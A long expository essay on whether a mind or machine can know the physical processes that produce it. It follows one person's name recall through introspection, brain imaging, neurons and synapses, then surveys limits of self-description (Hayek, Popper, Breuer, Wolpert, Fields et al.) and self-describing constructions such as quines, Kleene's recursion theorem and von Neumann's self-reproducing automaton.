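# Whether a mind can know the physical processes that produce it

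## The question and the distinctions it depends on

People can think about their own thinking, as when they notice that they are angry, doubt a memory, or wonder why a tune has come into their head. All of this depends on chemical and electrical events in the brain, but nobody notices them as chemical or electrical events. Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have asked whether a mind can know the physical processes that produce it, how complete that knowledge could be, and whether it would have to be inside the mind in some sense. Their answers often seem to contradict each other, partly because they really disagree and partly because the words "know", "produce" and "inside" each have several meanings.

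### One recalled name

Suppose that Ruth meets an old friend in the street, draws a blank for a second or two, and then says "Daniel".

She can report that she recognised the face, felt sure she knew the name, and then had it, but she can say much less about how she got it. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) takes an example from the psychologist George Miller. People asked for their mother's maiden name think of it at once, but when asked how they came up with it, they can usually say only that it just came to them. People can judge fairly well whether a name is in memory, even while they can't recall it, but they can report almost nothing about the search.

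A brain scan would provide different information. Burkhardt, Duffau and Herbet (2025), in *Networks for proper versus common name retrieval*, reviewed scans, studies of patients with brain damage, and operations in which surgeons stimulate an awake patient's brain. They concluded that finding a proper name depends on a widespread, mostly left-sided network, in which the front of the temporal lobe seems to matter more for names like "Daniel" than for words like "table". They also describe a rival theory that this region, on both sides of the brain, handles meaning in general and is not specialized for names. Ruth's scan would therefore probably show activity in this region, but experts would still disagree about the activity's function.

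The scan is also an indirect and delayed measure of brain activity. Functional MRI, the usual method, tracks oxygen in the blood, and the signal rises three to five seconds after a region becomes active, according to *Ultrafast Imaging of Physiological Brain Pulsations With Magnetic Resonance Encephalography* (2025). By then Ruth has already said the name. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured both this signal and the brain's oxygen use in 40 people who did mental arithmetic and recalled episodes from their own lives. In about 40% of the small blocks of tissue where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. Averaged over larger areas, a rising signal still accompanied rising oxygen use, but a falling signal was hard to interpret.

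Recording from single cells gives finer detail still. Surgeons treating severe epilepsy sometimes place electrodes deep in the temporal lobe to find where seizures start, and fine wires at the tips let researchers record individual neurons while the patient is awake. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes neurons that respond to one particular person across different photographs and to that person's written or spoken name. These cells tend to fire again when the patient recalls that person. Methods that pool the activity of many neurons miss these cells because their neighbours usually respond to unrelated things. If Ruth has cells like this for Daniel, an ordinary scan will not show them.

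The synapse, the junction where one neuron affects another, is the level below the cell. Jæger and Tveito (2026) simulated one common type in *Accurate computation of ionic concentrations in the synaptic cleft*. An electrical pulse reaches the end of the first neuron and opens calcium channels. Calcium flows in, and a sac about 40 nanometres across fuses with the cell's membrane and releases glutamate, a signalling chemical, into a gap 15 nanometres wide. Receptors on the far side begin to open within about a tenth of a millisecond, and more open over the next few tenths. Sodium, roughly eight times as concentrated outside the second neuron as inside, flows in, and some potassium flows out. The net current makes the second neuron more likely to fire. None of this is particular to Daniel, and much the same would happen if Ruth were remembering a phone number.

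### Levels of description, and some terms

These accounts describe a single recall at different levels. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on levels of analysis sets out the standard scheme, which comes from the vision scientist David Marr. One can describe what a system does and why, the procedure it uses, or the physical hardware that carries out the procedure. Ruth's brain supplies the name that goes with a face (function), by some route from the face to a memory of the person to the sound of the name (procedure), in neurons (hardware). A phone that matches faces to a contact list does a similar job with a different procedure and different hardware. Because one function can be carried out in many ways, Ruth can infer very little about how she remembered Daniel's name from the fact that she did, and even less about what her synapses were doing.

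"Level" is also commonly used for parts and wholes, as when molecules make up cells and cells make up organs. Eronen and Brooks treat this as the usual meaning in the life sciences. The philosopher Craver, in *Levels*, warns against confusing the two meanings. A synapse is one part of Ruth's brain, whereas a low-level description of her whole recall would have to cover all the relevant activity and how it is organised. Craver also thinks it awkward to say that such activity *causes* the thing it makes up. A heartbeat, for example, consists of the movements of the heart's chambers and is not a later event that they bring about. So when people say that synaptic events "produce" a recall, they often mean that the recall consists of them, although one synaptic event can also cause another.

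The **substrate** of a mind is the set of lower-level physical processes on which it runs. These are ion flows and synaptic chemistry in Ruth's case and electrical switching in a computer's. A **reflective system** is one that can form representations of its own states and use them in its reasoning or behaviour. The computer scientist Pattie Maes gives a stricter definition for programs, which requires the representation and the thing it represents to be causally connected. Her example is a robot arm whose position the program stores. Moving the arm changes the stored position, and changing the stored position moves the arm. Ruth meets the looser definition, because she noticed that she was stuck and stalled for time as a result. Her sense that the name was somewhere in her memory was a small piece of a **self-model**, a representation of a system that the same system holds and uses.

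**Introspection** is a way of learning about one's own current mental states that no one else can use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), a process counts as introspection only if it aims at knowledge of mental states, of one's own mind alone, and of the present or very recent past. Many philosophers also require that it be direct, or that it detect a state that already existed, but they disagree about these conditions. No major philosopher now thinks that introspection reaches the whole mind, let alone the whole brain. For instance, it cannot reach the early stages of vision.

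**Outside observation** is learning about a brain or a machine through the senses and instruments, as one would learn about any other object. Ruth does this when she reads her own brain scan. Unlike introspection, it carries the risk that someone will learn facts about herself without realizing that they are about her. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on self-consciousness illustrates this with Oedipus, who knew that the slayer of Laius would meet a terrible fate but did not know that he was the slayer. Similarly, if a technician hands Ruth an unlabelled scan of her brain, she can learn a good deal about her own temporal lobe without knowing that it is hers.

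### What "produced" can mean

Ruth's ability to recall names has a history as well as a mechanism. Semenza (2011), in *Naming with Proper Names*, speculated that social pressure may have favoured a brain system that picks out individuals separately from categories, which may help explain why proper names have partly separate machinery. Childhood also shaped this ability. Synapse density peaks in the first few years of life, and according to *Synaptic Vesicle Recycling at the Developing Presynapse* (2025), the connections formed then underlie most later information storage and behaviour. The brain also removes synapses, partly through immune cells called microglia. Much later, Ruth met Daniel and learned his name, which changed some of her synapses again.

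"The processes that produce a mind" can mean those that sustain it from moment to moment, or those that built it over a lifetime and over evolutionary time. The two kinds need different evidence. Even the most detailed examination of Ruth's brain during the recall would not settle what selection pressures her ancestors faced. The puzzle about self-knowledge mainly concerns the moment-to-moment processes, because these occur in the mind that is trying to know them. Ruth's evolutionary past is no harder for her to study than for anyone else.

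### How much one might know

The most demanding requirement is a **complete state description**, which specifies the exact present condition of every part of the system. A human brain has over a hundred trillion synapses. Reading out one number for each, at one per second, would take more than three million years. Each synapse would need far more than one number, since synapses are made up of thousands of distinct proteins, according to *Molecular Physiology of the Neuronal Synapse* (Ramírez-Expósito, Cueto-Ureña and Martínez-Martos, 2026).

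Knowledge of working principles requires much less, only an understanding of how a kind of system works in general. Their review is a good example. It explains which proteins pull the sac against the membrane and which one responds to calcium, but it does not describe the state of any particular synapse in Ruth's head.

Jæger and Tveito's simulation shows how much these two grades of knowledge can differ. They compared their full model with a simpler one that included the diffusion of ions but ignored electrical forces. Half a millisecond after release, the simpler model put the glutamate concentration at the centre of the gap about 50% higher than the full model did, but the peak current into the second neuron differed by only about 5%. Someone relying on the simpler model would be wrong about where the ions were but still nearly right about the signal that reached the second neuron.

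A person may also want to know which process caused a given thought. Ruth, for example, might ask why "Daniel" came to her then and not a minute later. *Cherry Pit Primes Brad Pitt* (2004) reports experiments in which young and older adults supplied words for definitions and, in between, named famous people from pictures. Recently answering "pit" made people more likely to come up with Brad Pitt's name and less likely to have it stuck on the tip of the tongue. Among participants who had not noticed the link, the older adults showed this benefit and the young ones did not, although in a second experiment designed to make the link harder to notice, both groups named the faces faster. Some people's recall therefore had a cause they were unaware of. But the evidence is about averages, so for any single correct answer, neither the participant nor the experimenter could be sure that the name would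 not have come anyway.

These three grades of knowledge do not come in a fixed order. The experimenters knew one cause of a recall without knowing anything about the synapses involved. A neuroscientist can know the principles thoroughly and have no idea why a particular name came to mind this morning. Even a complete state description of one instant would not identify a cause without the laws by which one state leads to the next.

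### What "internal" can mean

A representation may be internal in the sense that it is located in the body. If engineers put a recorder in Ruth's skull that logged the firing of her neurons for her doctors to download, the log would be internal in this sense, but it would affect her thinking no more than a file in the clinic would.

A representation may instead be internal because the system uses it in its own operation, as the program in Maes's example uses the stored position of the arm. Parts of the brain may monitor other parts in this way all the time without the person being aware of it. A person can also use a representation that is outside the body. Ruth, for example, may rely every day on a notebook in which she writes down the names she tends to forget.

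Through introspection, Ruth has access to her feeling that she knew the name, and to the name once it has come, but apparently not to whatever monitoring gave rise to the feeling.

### One question, several answers

Ruth can know her own substrate in the sense of learning its principles, for example by taking a course in neuroscience. The course will alter her synapses, which will store what she learns, and she will be able to use it. People with epilepsy already use similar knowledge when they agree to surgery because their doctors have shown them where their seizures begin. On present evidence, Ruth cannot learn the same principles by introspection, which gave her a name and a feeling of knowing but no information about glutamate.

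The cause of a particular recall is an intermediate case. Introspection did not reveal the effect of "pit" to the people who had missed the trick, but an experimenter could easily have told them, and they could then have used the information like any other. In practice, a mind cannot know its own complete state description, whichever meaning of "internal" one picks. It is disputed whether this is also impossible in principle, and whether a full record of Ruth's brain on an outside machine, which she could consult but never take in, would count as her knowledge.

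The main positions differ along these lines. The economist Friedrich Hayek denied that any system could know its own complete state, though he allowed that it could know the principle on which it works. Results in the theory of computation seem to point the other way, because a program can contain a full description of its own code, but whether they contradict Hayek depends on whether a description of code is also a description of a running state. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that minds have self-models but that these don't show the processes behind them. Other philosophers hold that introspection and neuroscience can describe the same events in different vocabularies, so a person might learn to recognise a brain process through introspection. Their critics reply that one description or the other would always leave something out. The biologist Humberto Maturana asked whether a living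 system can describe itself, and this question leads to another, whether the description has to be inside the knower, which some deny. Several of these claims can be tested directly on robots and language models, because engineers can compare what a machine represents about itself with measurements of the machine.

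## The view that no system can know its own complete state

Several writers have argued that Ruth could not know the complete state of her own brain, even with perfect instruments and unlimited time, because the knower would be part of the thing known. Some of their arguments concern how much information part of a system can hold about the whole. Others concern what happens when a system has to act on its own answers or answer questions about them.

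### Hayek's argument from complexity

Hayek's *The Sensory Order* (1952) treats the brain as an apparatus that classifies. On this account, two sounds seem alike because the nerve impulses they set off have similar effects on other impulses. The book treats explanation as a further kind of classifying, because a person explaining something builds a model of it from elements the mind has already sorted into kinds.

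Hayek argued that a brain can never fully explain its own operations. An apparatus that distinguishes every combination of *n* yes-or-no properties needs 2ⁿ different responses, or 1,024 for ten properties. Hayek concluded that any classifying apparatus must have a more complex structure than the objects it classifies, so a brain can explain only things simpler than itself. For this reason, he thought that people would never be able to replace talk of thoughts and sensations with a purely physical description.

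Hayek did think that a brain could learn the principles by which it works. He called this kind of knowledge an **explanation of the principle**. His later essays use the theory of evolution as an example. It explains how species arise, but nobody can use it to predict which species will exist in a million years. Hayek also allowed that people who knew the brain's principle might build a machine that reproduced a brain's action and predicted its behaviour. By his own reasoning, the builders could use the machine's predictions but could not fully explain the machine, just as they could not fully explain the brain.

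Hayek's argument is weakest where it infers the complexity of the apparatus from the number of combinations of properties. Ten two-way switches have 1,024 combined settings, so an apparatus may need only about as many switches as the object has properties, plus some parts to do the sorting. It can also examine the properties one at a time and record the results elsewhere. Engineers work with chips this way. No engineer can keep billions of transistors in mind, but a team with design software can look up any one of them and explain what it does. Hayek could reply that the team and its software form a larger system than the chip, and that this larger system does not fully explain itself. That is fair, but Ruth wanted to know about her brain, and for that she doesn't need a full account of the library she uses.

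Compression is another problem for Hayek's argument. A short program can print a billion digits of pi, and someone who understands the program understands how every digit arises. Regularities in the brain, such as the common types of synapse, can likewise shorten a description of it. It is less clear how far anyone could compress the strengths of Ruth's individual synapses, since many depend on accidents of her life, like meeting Daniel. Compression therefore helps most with the working principles, which Hayek already thought people could know. His argument makes it plausible that nobody could hold a complete explanation of a brain in their head all at once, but it doesn't prove even this, because he never defined "complexity" precisely enough for a proof.

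### Predictions that change the predictor

In two 1950 papers, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that a calculating machine could not fully predict its own future even in classical physics, where the present state and the laws together fix everything that follows. One of his arguments borrows from *Tristram Shandy*, the novel whose narrator spends a year writing about the first day of his life and so falls further behind the longer he writes. A machine that records its own present state changes in the act of recording. It must then record that change, which changes it again, so its record is never up to date. *Physical unknowables* uses the term "intrinsic" for observers embedded in the systems they observe. The difficulty concerns the present and the future. The machine could still have a complete record of a past state if it had room to store it.

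Donald MacKay, a physicist who turned to brain research, developed a version of this view that concerns belief in a 1960 article on free choice. Suppose that a scientist has a complete and correct description of Ruth's brain and offers it to her. MacKay assumed that every change in what a person believes goes with some change in the brain. If Ruth comes to believe the description, her brain changes, and the description is out of date. The scientist could instead write a description that will become correct once she believes it, but it is incorrect until then, so she makes no mistake if she rejects it. MacKay concluded that there is no complete description of her present brain that Ruth would be mistaken to reject, although observers who don't tell her about it may all be right to accept one.

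Economists had already worked on the second kind of description, the kind that becomes true when believed. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, asked whether a forecaster could publish a correct prediction when the public would react to it. Suppose a candidate would get 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast or if the forecast were 50%. For every point above 50 in the forecast, she loses a fifth of a point because some voters side with the underdog. If the published forecast were 60%, she would get 58%, so the forecast would be wrong. A forecast of about 58.3% would be correct. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast and both lie between 0 and 100%, at least one forecast, called a fixed point, must come true when published.

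In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist and computer scientist Wolpert (2007) makes a similar complaint about an earlier argument that a prediction cannot take account of how learning it will affect the person. He points out that control engineers have well-established methods for dealing with such effects.

The fixed-point reply shows that a prediction does not fail merely because its subject hears it. But if Ruth has decided to order tea when told she will order coffee, and coffee when told she will order tea, no prediction announced to her can come true, because her response jumps from one option to the other. Even where a fixed point exists, Ruth may be unable to find it. The reply also works most easily for predictions of something small, like a vote share. A complete description of her brain would have to include the part of the brain that stored the description, and the economists'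 argument does not show that the description would fit there.

MacKay's conclusion still partly holds, because it was about what Ruth is bound to accept and he had already considered descriptions that become true when someone believes them. Neither he nor Popper gave a reason why she could not know how brains work, or learn later why she ordered tea.

### An observer inside the system it observes

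The problem of fit has an exact form that does not depend on belief. Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. An observer is anything that stores information in its own internal state. The result holds in classical and quantum physics, whether the system changes by fixed laws or partly by chance. Mayburov (2002), in *Quantum Measurement Problem and Systems Selfdescription in Operators Algebras Formalism*, restates the theorem for both human brains and automatic devices and gives consciousness no role in it.

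The proof uses two maps between the states of the whole system and the states of the observer. The restriction map takes a state of the whole and returns the observer's part of it. The inference map takes the observer's state and returns what the observer may conclude about the whole, though *Information Constraints in Quantum Measurements and State Collapse* (2010) notes that this result can be ambiguous. Breuer's theorem also requires proper inclusion, which means that the whole has at least two different states in which the observer's state is the same. According to *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008), every nontrivial case has at least one such pair. In classical physics, this is because the observer has fewer independent ways to vary than the whole does.

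The observer's own state is the same whether the whole is in state *s* or state *t*. The observer stores information in its own state, so any conclusion it reaches is part of that state and must also be the same in both cases. If it concludes that the whole is in *s*, it is wrong whenever the whole is in *t*, and the reverse holds if it concludes *t*. The conclusion "*s* or *t*" is safe but incomplete. Therefore the observer cannot tell the two states apart.

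In a small example, a system has three bits, and the first two are the observer. The whole system has eight possible states and the observer has four. The right-hand column of the table applies to the same system under a law that the third bit is 1 exactly when the first two differ.

| Observer's two bits | States the whole could be in | The same, given the law |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000 or 001 | 000 |
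| 01 | 010 or 011 | 011 |
| 10 | 100 or 101 | 101 |
| 11 | 110 or 111 | 110 |

Without the law, each state of the two-bit observer is compatible with two states of the three-bit whole. With the law, only four of the eight states can occur, and each has a different observer state. The observer's two bits therefore determine the third, and proper inclusion, which requires different states of the whole to share an observer state, fails. Two bits are too few to store the law itself, so the knowledge must lie either in how the system uses its bits or with someone who knows the law and reads them. If the law held only nine times out of ten, the observer would have only a good guess at the third bit.

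The observer can also create such a link by measuring. If it copies the third bit into its own second bit, those two bits agree from then on, and the whole must be in state 000, 011, 100 or 111. The observer can then tell which from its own bits. It knows the complete present state, but copying overwrote its second bit, and the old value is lost unless something else kept a record. Breuer's theorem still holds, because the observer cannot distinguish 000 from 001 if both are possible. Under the theorem, no observer can distinguish every state of the whole, but an observer can sometimes know the state the whole is actually in.

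In Ruth's case, the parts of her brain that hold her self-model correspond to the observer, and her whole brain corresponds to the three-bit system. If some of her synapses could be slightly stronger or weaker without any difference in those parts, her self-model cannot record their exact strengths. A law that fixed the state of every synapse from the state of those parts at the same instant would remove the problem, but nobody has found one. Known laws describe how one brain state leads to the next. Many looser regularities exist, so partial knowledge is easy to get. Ruth's brain does seem unable to hold a complete description of its own current state, though the theorem does not prevent an outside recorder from holding one.

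Quantum mechanics gives an outside observer a further advantage, unrelated to storage space. Breuer derived as a corollary that observers cannot measure certain quantum correlations between themselves and an outside system. Mayburov describes an observer who measures a particle in a superposition, a combination of two states. Afterwards the particle and the observer's record are in a joint superposition. Someone outside could in principle measure a quantity that distinguishes this from an ordinary mixture, in which one outcome or the other has happened, but the observer inside cannot, because measuring that quantity is incompatible with reading the record. It is unknown whether anything like this matters for thought and memory in brains, and the classical argument does not depend on it.

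Aerts (2018) uses a different argument in *Undecidable classical properties of observers* to reach a similar conclusion, that no observer can perfectly observe its own state. He calls an observer perfect for a property if it gives the right yes-or-no answer whatever state the observed system is in. He also assumes that the observer can swap its "yes" and "no" answers. If an observer judges whether it is perfect for one of its own properties and correctly answers "no", it has made a perfect observation and should have answered "yes".

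His paper allows for more self-knowledge than this suggests. Real observers can be right with high probability, and a second observer can check the first, though the second then faces the same problem about itself. The proof is also less secure than Breuer's. It infers that an observer is reliable about the original property because it correctly reports on its own reliability, which does not obviously follow. For example, a broken thermometer with an accurate warning light correctly reports that it is broken, but its temperature readings are still unreliable.

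### A question that every device gets wrong

*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (Wolpert, 2017) avoids these difficulties by assuming almost nothing about what observers are like. It begins with the set *U* of all possible histories of the universe and defines an inference device as a pair of functions (*X*, *Y*) on that set. *X* gives the device's setup in each history, including the question put to it. *Y* gives its answer, 1 for yes or −1 for no, and each answer occurs in at least one history. A scientist with a telescope, a weather computer and a person trying to remember something all fit this definition.

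Let Γ be some fact about the universe that can take at least two values, such as whether it is cloudy in Greenwich at noon. The device infers Γ if, for every value γ that Γ can take, some setup *x* guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is Γ equal to γ?". In other words, in every history where *X* = *x*, the answer *Y* is 1 if Γ = γ and −1 otherwise. Wolpert gives a minimal example with three histories:

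| History | Setup *X* | Answer *Y* | Fact Γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 (yes) | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 (no) | 1 |
| c | 1 | −1 (no) | 2 |

Setup 1 occurs in histories a and c. The device answers yes in a, where Γ is 1, and no in c, where Γ is 2, so this setup always gives the right answer to "Is Γ equal to 1?". Setup 2 occurs only in history b, where Γ is 1 and the device answers no, which is the right answer to "Is Γ equal to 2?". The device therefore infers Γ. This standard is lenient, since a device can meet it by accident or while answering some other question.

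Even so, no device can infer its own answer, *Y*. To do so, it would need a setup that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is your answer no?". In any history with that setup, if the device answers "yes", its answer is not no, so "yes" is incorrect. If it answers "no", the correct answer was "yes". Either way it is wrong, so no such setup exists.

The same argument works for questions that don't mention the device. Each possible state of the universe in which a computer's display reads "yes" at eleven o'clock leads, by the laws of physics, to a state at noon. If the computer is asked before eleven whether the universe at noon will be outside this set of noon states, it cannot be sure of displaying the right answer at eleven, even if its program contains that answer. Wolpert takes this as a limited refutation of Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined an intellect that could calculate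 the whole future from the present. The result does not depend on chaos, quantum mechanics or any limit on computing power.

Wolpert's theorem is very general, but it rules out little knowledge. Each device has some facts it cannot infer, but Wolpert also proves that for every fact, some possible device can infer it. Ruth cannot correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?", but a friend who knows her well might predict her answer, and Ruth can report it accurately a minute later because the report is a separate answer. The theorem also doesn't show that there is any synapse she cannot know about.

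If Ruth and the friend can each consider any question, regardless of what the other is considering, they cannot both infer each other's answers. Wolpert illustrates this by asking Bob whether Alice is thinking "yes" and asking Alice whether Bob is *not* thinking "yes". They cannot both be right, because Bob would have to be thinking "yes" exactly when Alice was, and Alice would have to be thinking "yes" exactly when Bob was not. A supervisor who combined the abilities of several devices would be another device, so there would be a question it could not answer.

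### Boundaries and black boxes

*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) presents the most ambitious of these results, which concerns what systems can find out about their own workings. The paper models any system as separated from its environment by a boundary that carries a limited number of bits. The system learns about the environment only by reading those bits, and it needs a physical standard inside itself to read them against, just as measuring a length in metres requires a metre stick. Physicists call this standard a quantum reference frame, and here it amounts to a measuring device together with whatever gives its readings their meaning.

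Their Theorem 1 has four parts. First, a system cannot use one of its measuring devices to determine how many independent parts that device has, how much of the boundary it reads, or its complete input–output function, meaning what it would do with every possible input. Second, the system cannot use the device to determine these things about its other devices. Third, it cannot determine the size or input–output function of a device belonging to another system. Fourth, one component of a system cannot determine either of these for a device in another component.

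Fields and colleagues prove the first part by counting bits. A device that reads and interprets *m* bits of the boundary needs more than *m* two-valued parts, unless *m* is very small. It therefore has more parts than it can read bits, and they conclude that it cannot count its own parts. This conclusion seems unjustified as a claim about storage, because a device with 1,000 parts needs only ten bits to store that number, which its manufacturer might have supplied. The argument is more convincing if the device has to discover the number by inspecting its parts, because it cannot inspect them all.

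Fields and colleagues also appeal to an older theorem by the computer scientist Edward Moore, which gives firmer support. Moore showed that no finite series of tests on a sealed box can establish what function the box computes. Even if a lamp has lit at each of a million button presses, the box may contain a counter that will keep the lamp off at the next press. Fields and colleagues apply this theorem to a system that tests itself.

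Three corollaries follow. One component of a system cannot deliberately change another component's measuring device from one specific form to another. It also cannot detect the shifts of context that make another component switch devices, although it may detect a change in the other's behaviour. And every system will receive some inputs that it could not have predicted, however many layers of self-monitoring it has. The first corollary does not rule out self-control, because components can still influence each other in ordinary ways, just as a thermostat keeps a room warm without any representation of how the boiler works.

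Fields and colleagues accept that systems can have and use models of themselves. They hold that such models must be heuristic, meaning useful but not guaranteed, and that a system can learn them only with help from its environment and cannot fully test them. They also describe self-knowledge as "fundamentally confabulatory", but this does not follow. Confabulation is the sincere invention of false explanations, and an incomplete or unproven model may still be true of what it covers.

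Fields and colleagues' main example from computing is an artificial neural network during training. In one phase, its units process examples while the connection strengths stay fixed. In the next, a correction signal adjusts the connections. A separate controller switches between the two phases. Each unit passes on a number that later units can use, and each connection has a strength that only that connection uses. From this, the researchers conclude that no component has access to the network's overall design or to the function it computes, and that the network cannot represent to itself whether it is in training. They add that sending it the controller's signal would not help, because the signal would be constant within each phase.

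That last argument is doubtful if "in training" means what engineers usually mean by it. A network processes inputs both during training and afterwards, so if a signal had a different value in each period, the units could use the difference. The network might also pick up clues from the inputs themselves, and researchers can test whether language models do so. The theorem supports a weaker claim, that a network cannot work out its entire design and function from its inputs.

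Suppose surgeons give Ruth an accurate blueprint of her brain. Theorem 1 does not prevent her from having it, using it or being right about what it shows. She could not prove by testing herself that it was complete and correct, but neither could the surgeons by testing her, because the theorem applies equally to knowledge of other systems. Fields and colleagues write that "self" models are "other" models. They also cite Rice's theorem, by which no general method can work out from a program's text what the program will do, but a blueprint could still describe the parts correctly. By their standard, nobody has complete knowledge of a toaster. If engineers nevertheless know how toasters work, Ruth can know how her brain works in the same way, including by learning from other people.

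### The appeal to Gödel

Many writers on these limits refer to the logician Kurt Gödel. In 1931 he proved that any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a mechanical procedure can list, leaves some arithmetical statements neither provable nor disprovable. Hayek suggested in a 1962 essay that this might be a special case of a wider principle that conscious thought always depends on some rules it cannot state. Aerts compares an observer who judges its own imperfection to Gödel's unprovable sentence. Fields and colleagues call their third corollary an analogue of the theorem, with "received" in place of "true" and "predicted" in place of "provable".

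Ludwig van den Hauwe examined Hayek's version in *Hayek, Gödel, and the case for methodological dualism* (2011) and concluded that its connection to Gödel's theorem is an analogy or a metaphor. That seems right. Gödel's theorem is about which statements follow from a set of axioms, not how much a physical system can store about itself or whether it can measure its own parts. A brain is also not obviously a set of axioms, let alone a consistent one. Ruth's ignorance of her synapses is an ordinary lack of information, some of which a surgeon with the right instruments could supply, but no amount of observation would let anyone prove or disprove one of Gödel's undecidable statements from the same axioms.

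Gödel, Aerts and Wolpert all construct a case in which a system's verdict is about that same verdict, with yes and no reversed. But Wolpert's proof takes a few lines and needs no arithmetic, so citing Gödel does not strengthen it.

The comparison with Gödel's theorem may even favour the opposing view. To construct his unprovable statement, Gödel first had to show that arithmetic can describe its own formulas and proofs, which he did by giving each one a number. A formal system can therefore contain a full and correct description of its own rules even though it cannot settle some arithmetical questions.

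## The view that a system can contain a description of itself

Computer scientists have designed machines that hold complete and correct descriptions of themselves. They found ways around the obvious objection that such a description would also have to describe itself, and then describe that description, without end. It is less clear what these descriptions leave out.

### A map of England on English soil

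The American philosopher Josiah Royce illustrated the problem in an 1899 essay, *The One, the Many, and the Infinite*. He imagined someone levelling a patch of English ground and drawing a perfect map of England on it, with a separate mark for every detail of the country's surface. The map is now part of that surface, so it must include a smaller map of itself, which must include a smaller one still. If the series ended in a map with no map inside it, the original map would not be perfect.

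Royce conceded that nobody could draw such a map, but he did not think the endless series was a contradiction. He relied on the mathematician Richard Dedekind, who had defined an infinite collection as one that matches a part of itself, member for member. The whole numbers match the even numbers, 1 with 2, 2 with 4, and so on. Dedekind's own example was the realm of his thoughts, since he could pair each thought with the further thought that he could think it. Royce concluded that a complete self would have to be a system of this kind, but he added that nobody's mental life is like this from moment to moment.

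By Dedekind's definition, a finite collection cannot be paired one-to-one with only part of itself. If Ruth's brain has finitely many parts, no region of it can contain a separate mark for every part of the whole. But this limit applies only to descriptions that require a separate mark for each detail. A builder, for example, can follow the instruction "cover the floor with white tiles" without a drawing that shows every tile.

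### A program that prints itself

Some programs print their own text without reading it from a file. Programmers call them quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, give an example in the programming language Python. A slightly shorter version is:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text between the quotation marks is a template, and the first half of the line stores it under the name `c`. The second half, `print(c % c)`, fills in the template, using the template itself as the filling, and prints the result. In Python, `%r` marks a gap for a quoted copy of the filling, and `%%` stands for a single `%`. The output therefore has three pieces:

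1. the start of the template, `c = `
2. the whole template in quotation marks, `'c = %r; print(c %% c)'`
3. the rest of the template, `; print(c % c)`

Together these make up the original line. The line has 41 characters and the template has 21. The template has a two-character gap where its copy will go, instead of a smaller copy of itself, so the regress never starts.

A program can do more with its own text than print it. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved the second recursion theorem, which shows that whatever a computer can do with a program's text, some program does with its own. More precisely, if a computer can produce a result *f*(*x*, *y*) from a program's text *x* and an input *y*, then there is a program *e* that produces *f*(*e*, *y*) for any input *y*. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) describes *f* as a "blueprint" for what a program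 should do with its own code, and notes that a computer can work out *e* from *f*.

The proof uses the same trick as the one-line program. Let *d*(*x*) be the text of program *x* with that same text built in as its first input. A program can produce *d*(*x*) by editing text. Let *p* be a program that takes two inputs, *x* and *y*, computes *d*(*x*), and performs the task on *d*(*x*) and *y*. Let *e* be *d*(*p*), which is *p* with its own text built in. When *e* runs on *y*, it does what *p* does with the inputs *p* and *y*, which is to compute *d*(*p*) and perform the task on *d*(*p*) and *y*. Since *d*(*p*) is *e*, the program performs the task on its own text and *y*.

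*A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) describes a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. Zhang and colleagues describe another program that simulates its own code for a fixed number of steps. The textbook author Nigel Cutland called this "introspection".

Wolpert, who proved that no device can infer its own answer, has also argued for a kind of self-containment. In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis* (2025), he uses Kleene's theorem and the physical Church–Turing thesis (roughly, that a computer could simulate any physical process) to prove that people might be living in a simulation that they themselves are running. The proof shows that this is possible, but not how to write the program. Kleene's theorem also puts no limit on a computer's memory or running time, whereas a human brain has little of either to spare.

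### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. It seems that a builder must be more complex than anything it builds, because it must contain a complete plan of the product as well as the tools to make it. Hayek's argument about explanation is similar. Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, published after his death, describes the difficulty using imaginary machines laid out on a grid of squares. By his method of description, a machine in a rectangle of *N* squares needs a description at least 2*N* + 12 squares long, which can't fit inside the rectangle.

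Von Neumann had already outlined a solution in a lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a machine floating in a reservoir with a large supply of spare parts of about a dozen kinds.

| Component | What it is or does |
|---|---|
| A | Builds any machine from a description |
| B | Copies any description |
| C | Controls A and B |
| D | A, B and C together |
| I | A description of D |
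| E | D with I inserted |

C first makes A build a new D by following the description I. C then makes B copy I, inserts the copy into the new D, and releases the result, which is a second E. The machine uses the description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as data to copy without interpreting. The one-line program also uses its template twice, as the text to fill in and as the text inserted into it.

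The description I covers D but not E, so it does not have to describe itself. Von Neumann pointed out that there is no vicious circle, because D is complete before anyone adds I, and adding I does not change D.

He also explained why B copies the description and not the machine. To copy something, B has to probe it piece by piece. A working machine might react to the probing and change before B had finished, but a description doesn't change. Von Neumann thought it very likely that any method of copying a machine without a description would fail. His worry resembles Popper's and MacKay's, that recording a system changes it, and he avoided the problem by having B copy only the description.

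### What the genome leaves to the cell

Von Neumann compared the description I to genes and the copier B to whatever duplicates them. He made the comparison in a 1948 lecture, five years before the discovery of DNA's double helix, and it has held up well. A cell reads its genes to make proteins, and before it divides it copies its whole DNA sequence, regardless of what the sequence codes for.

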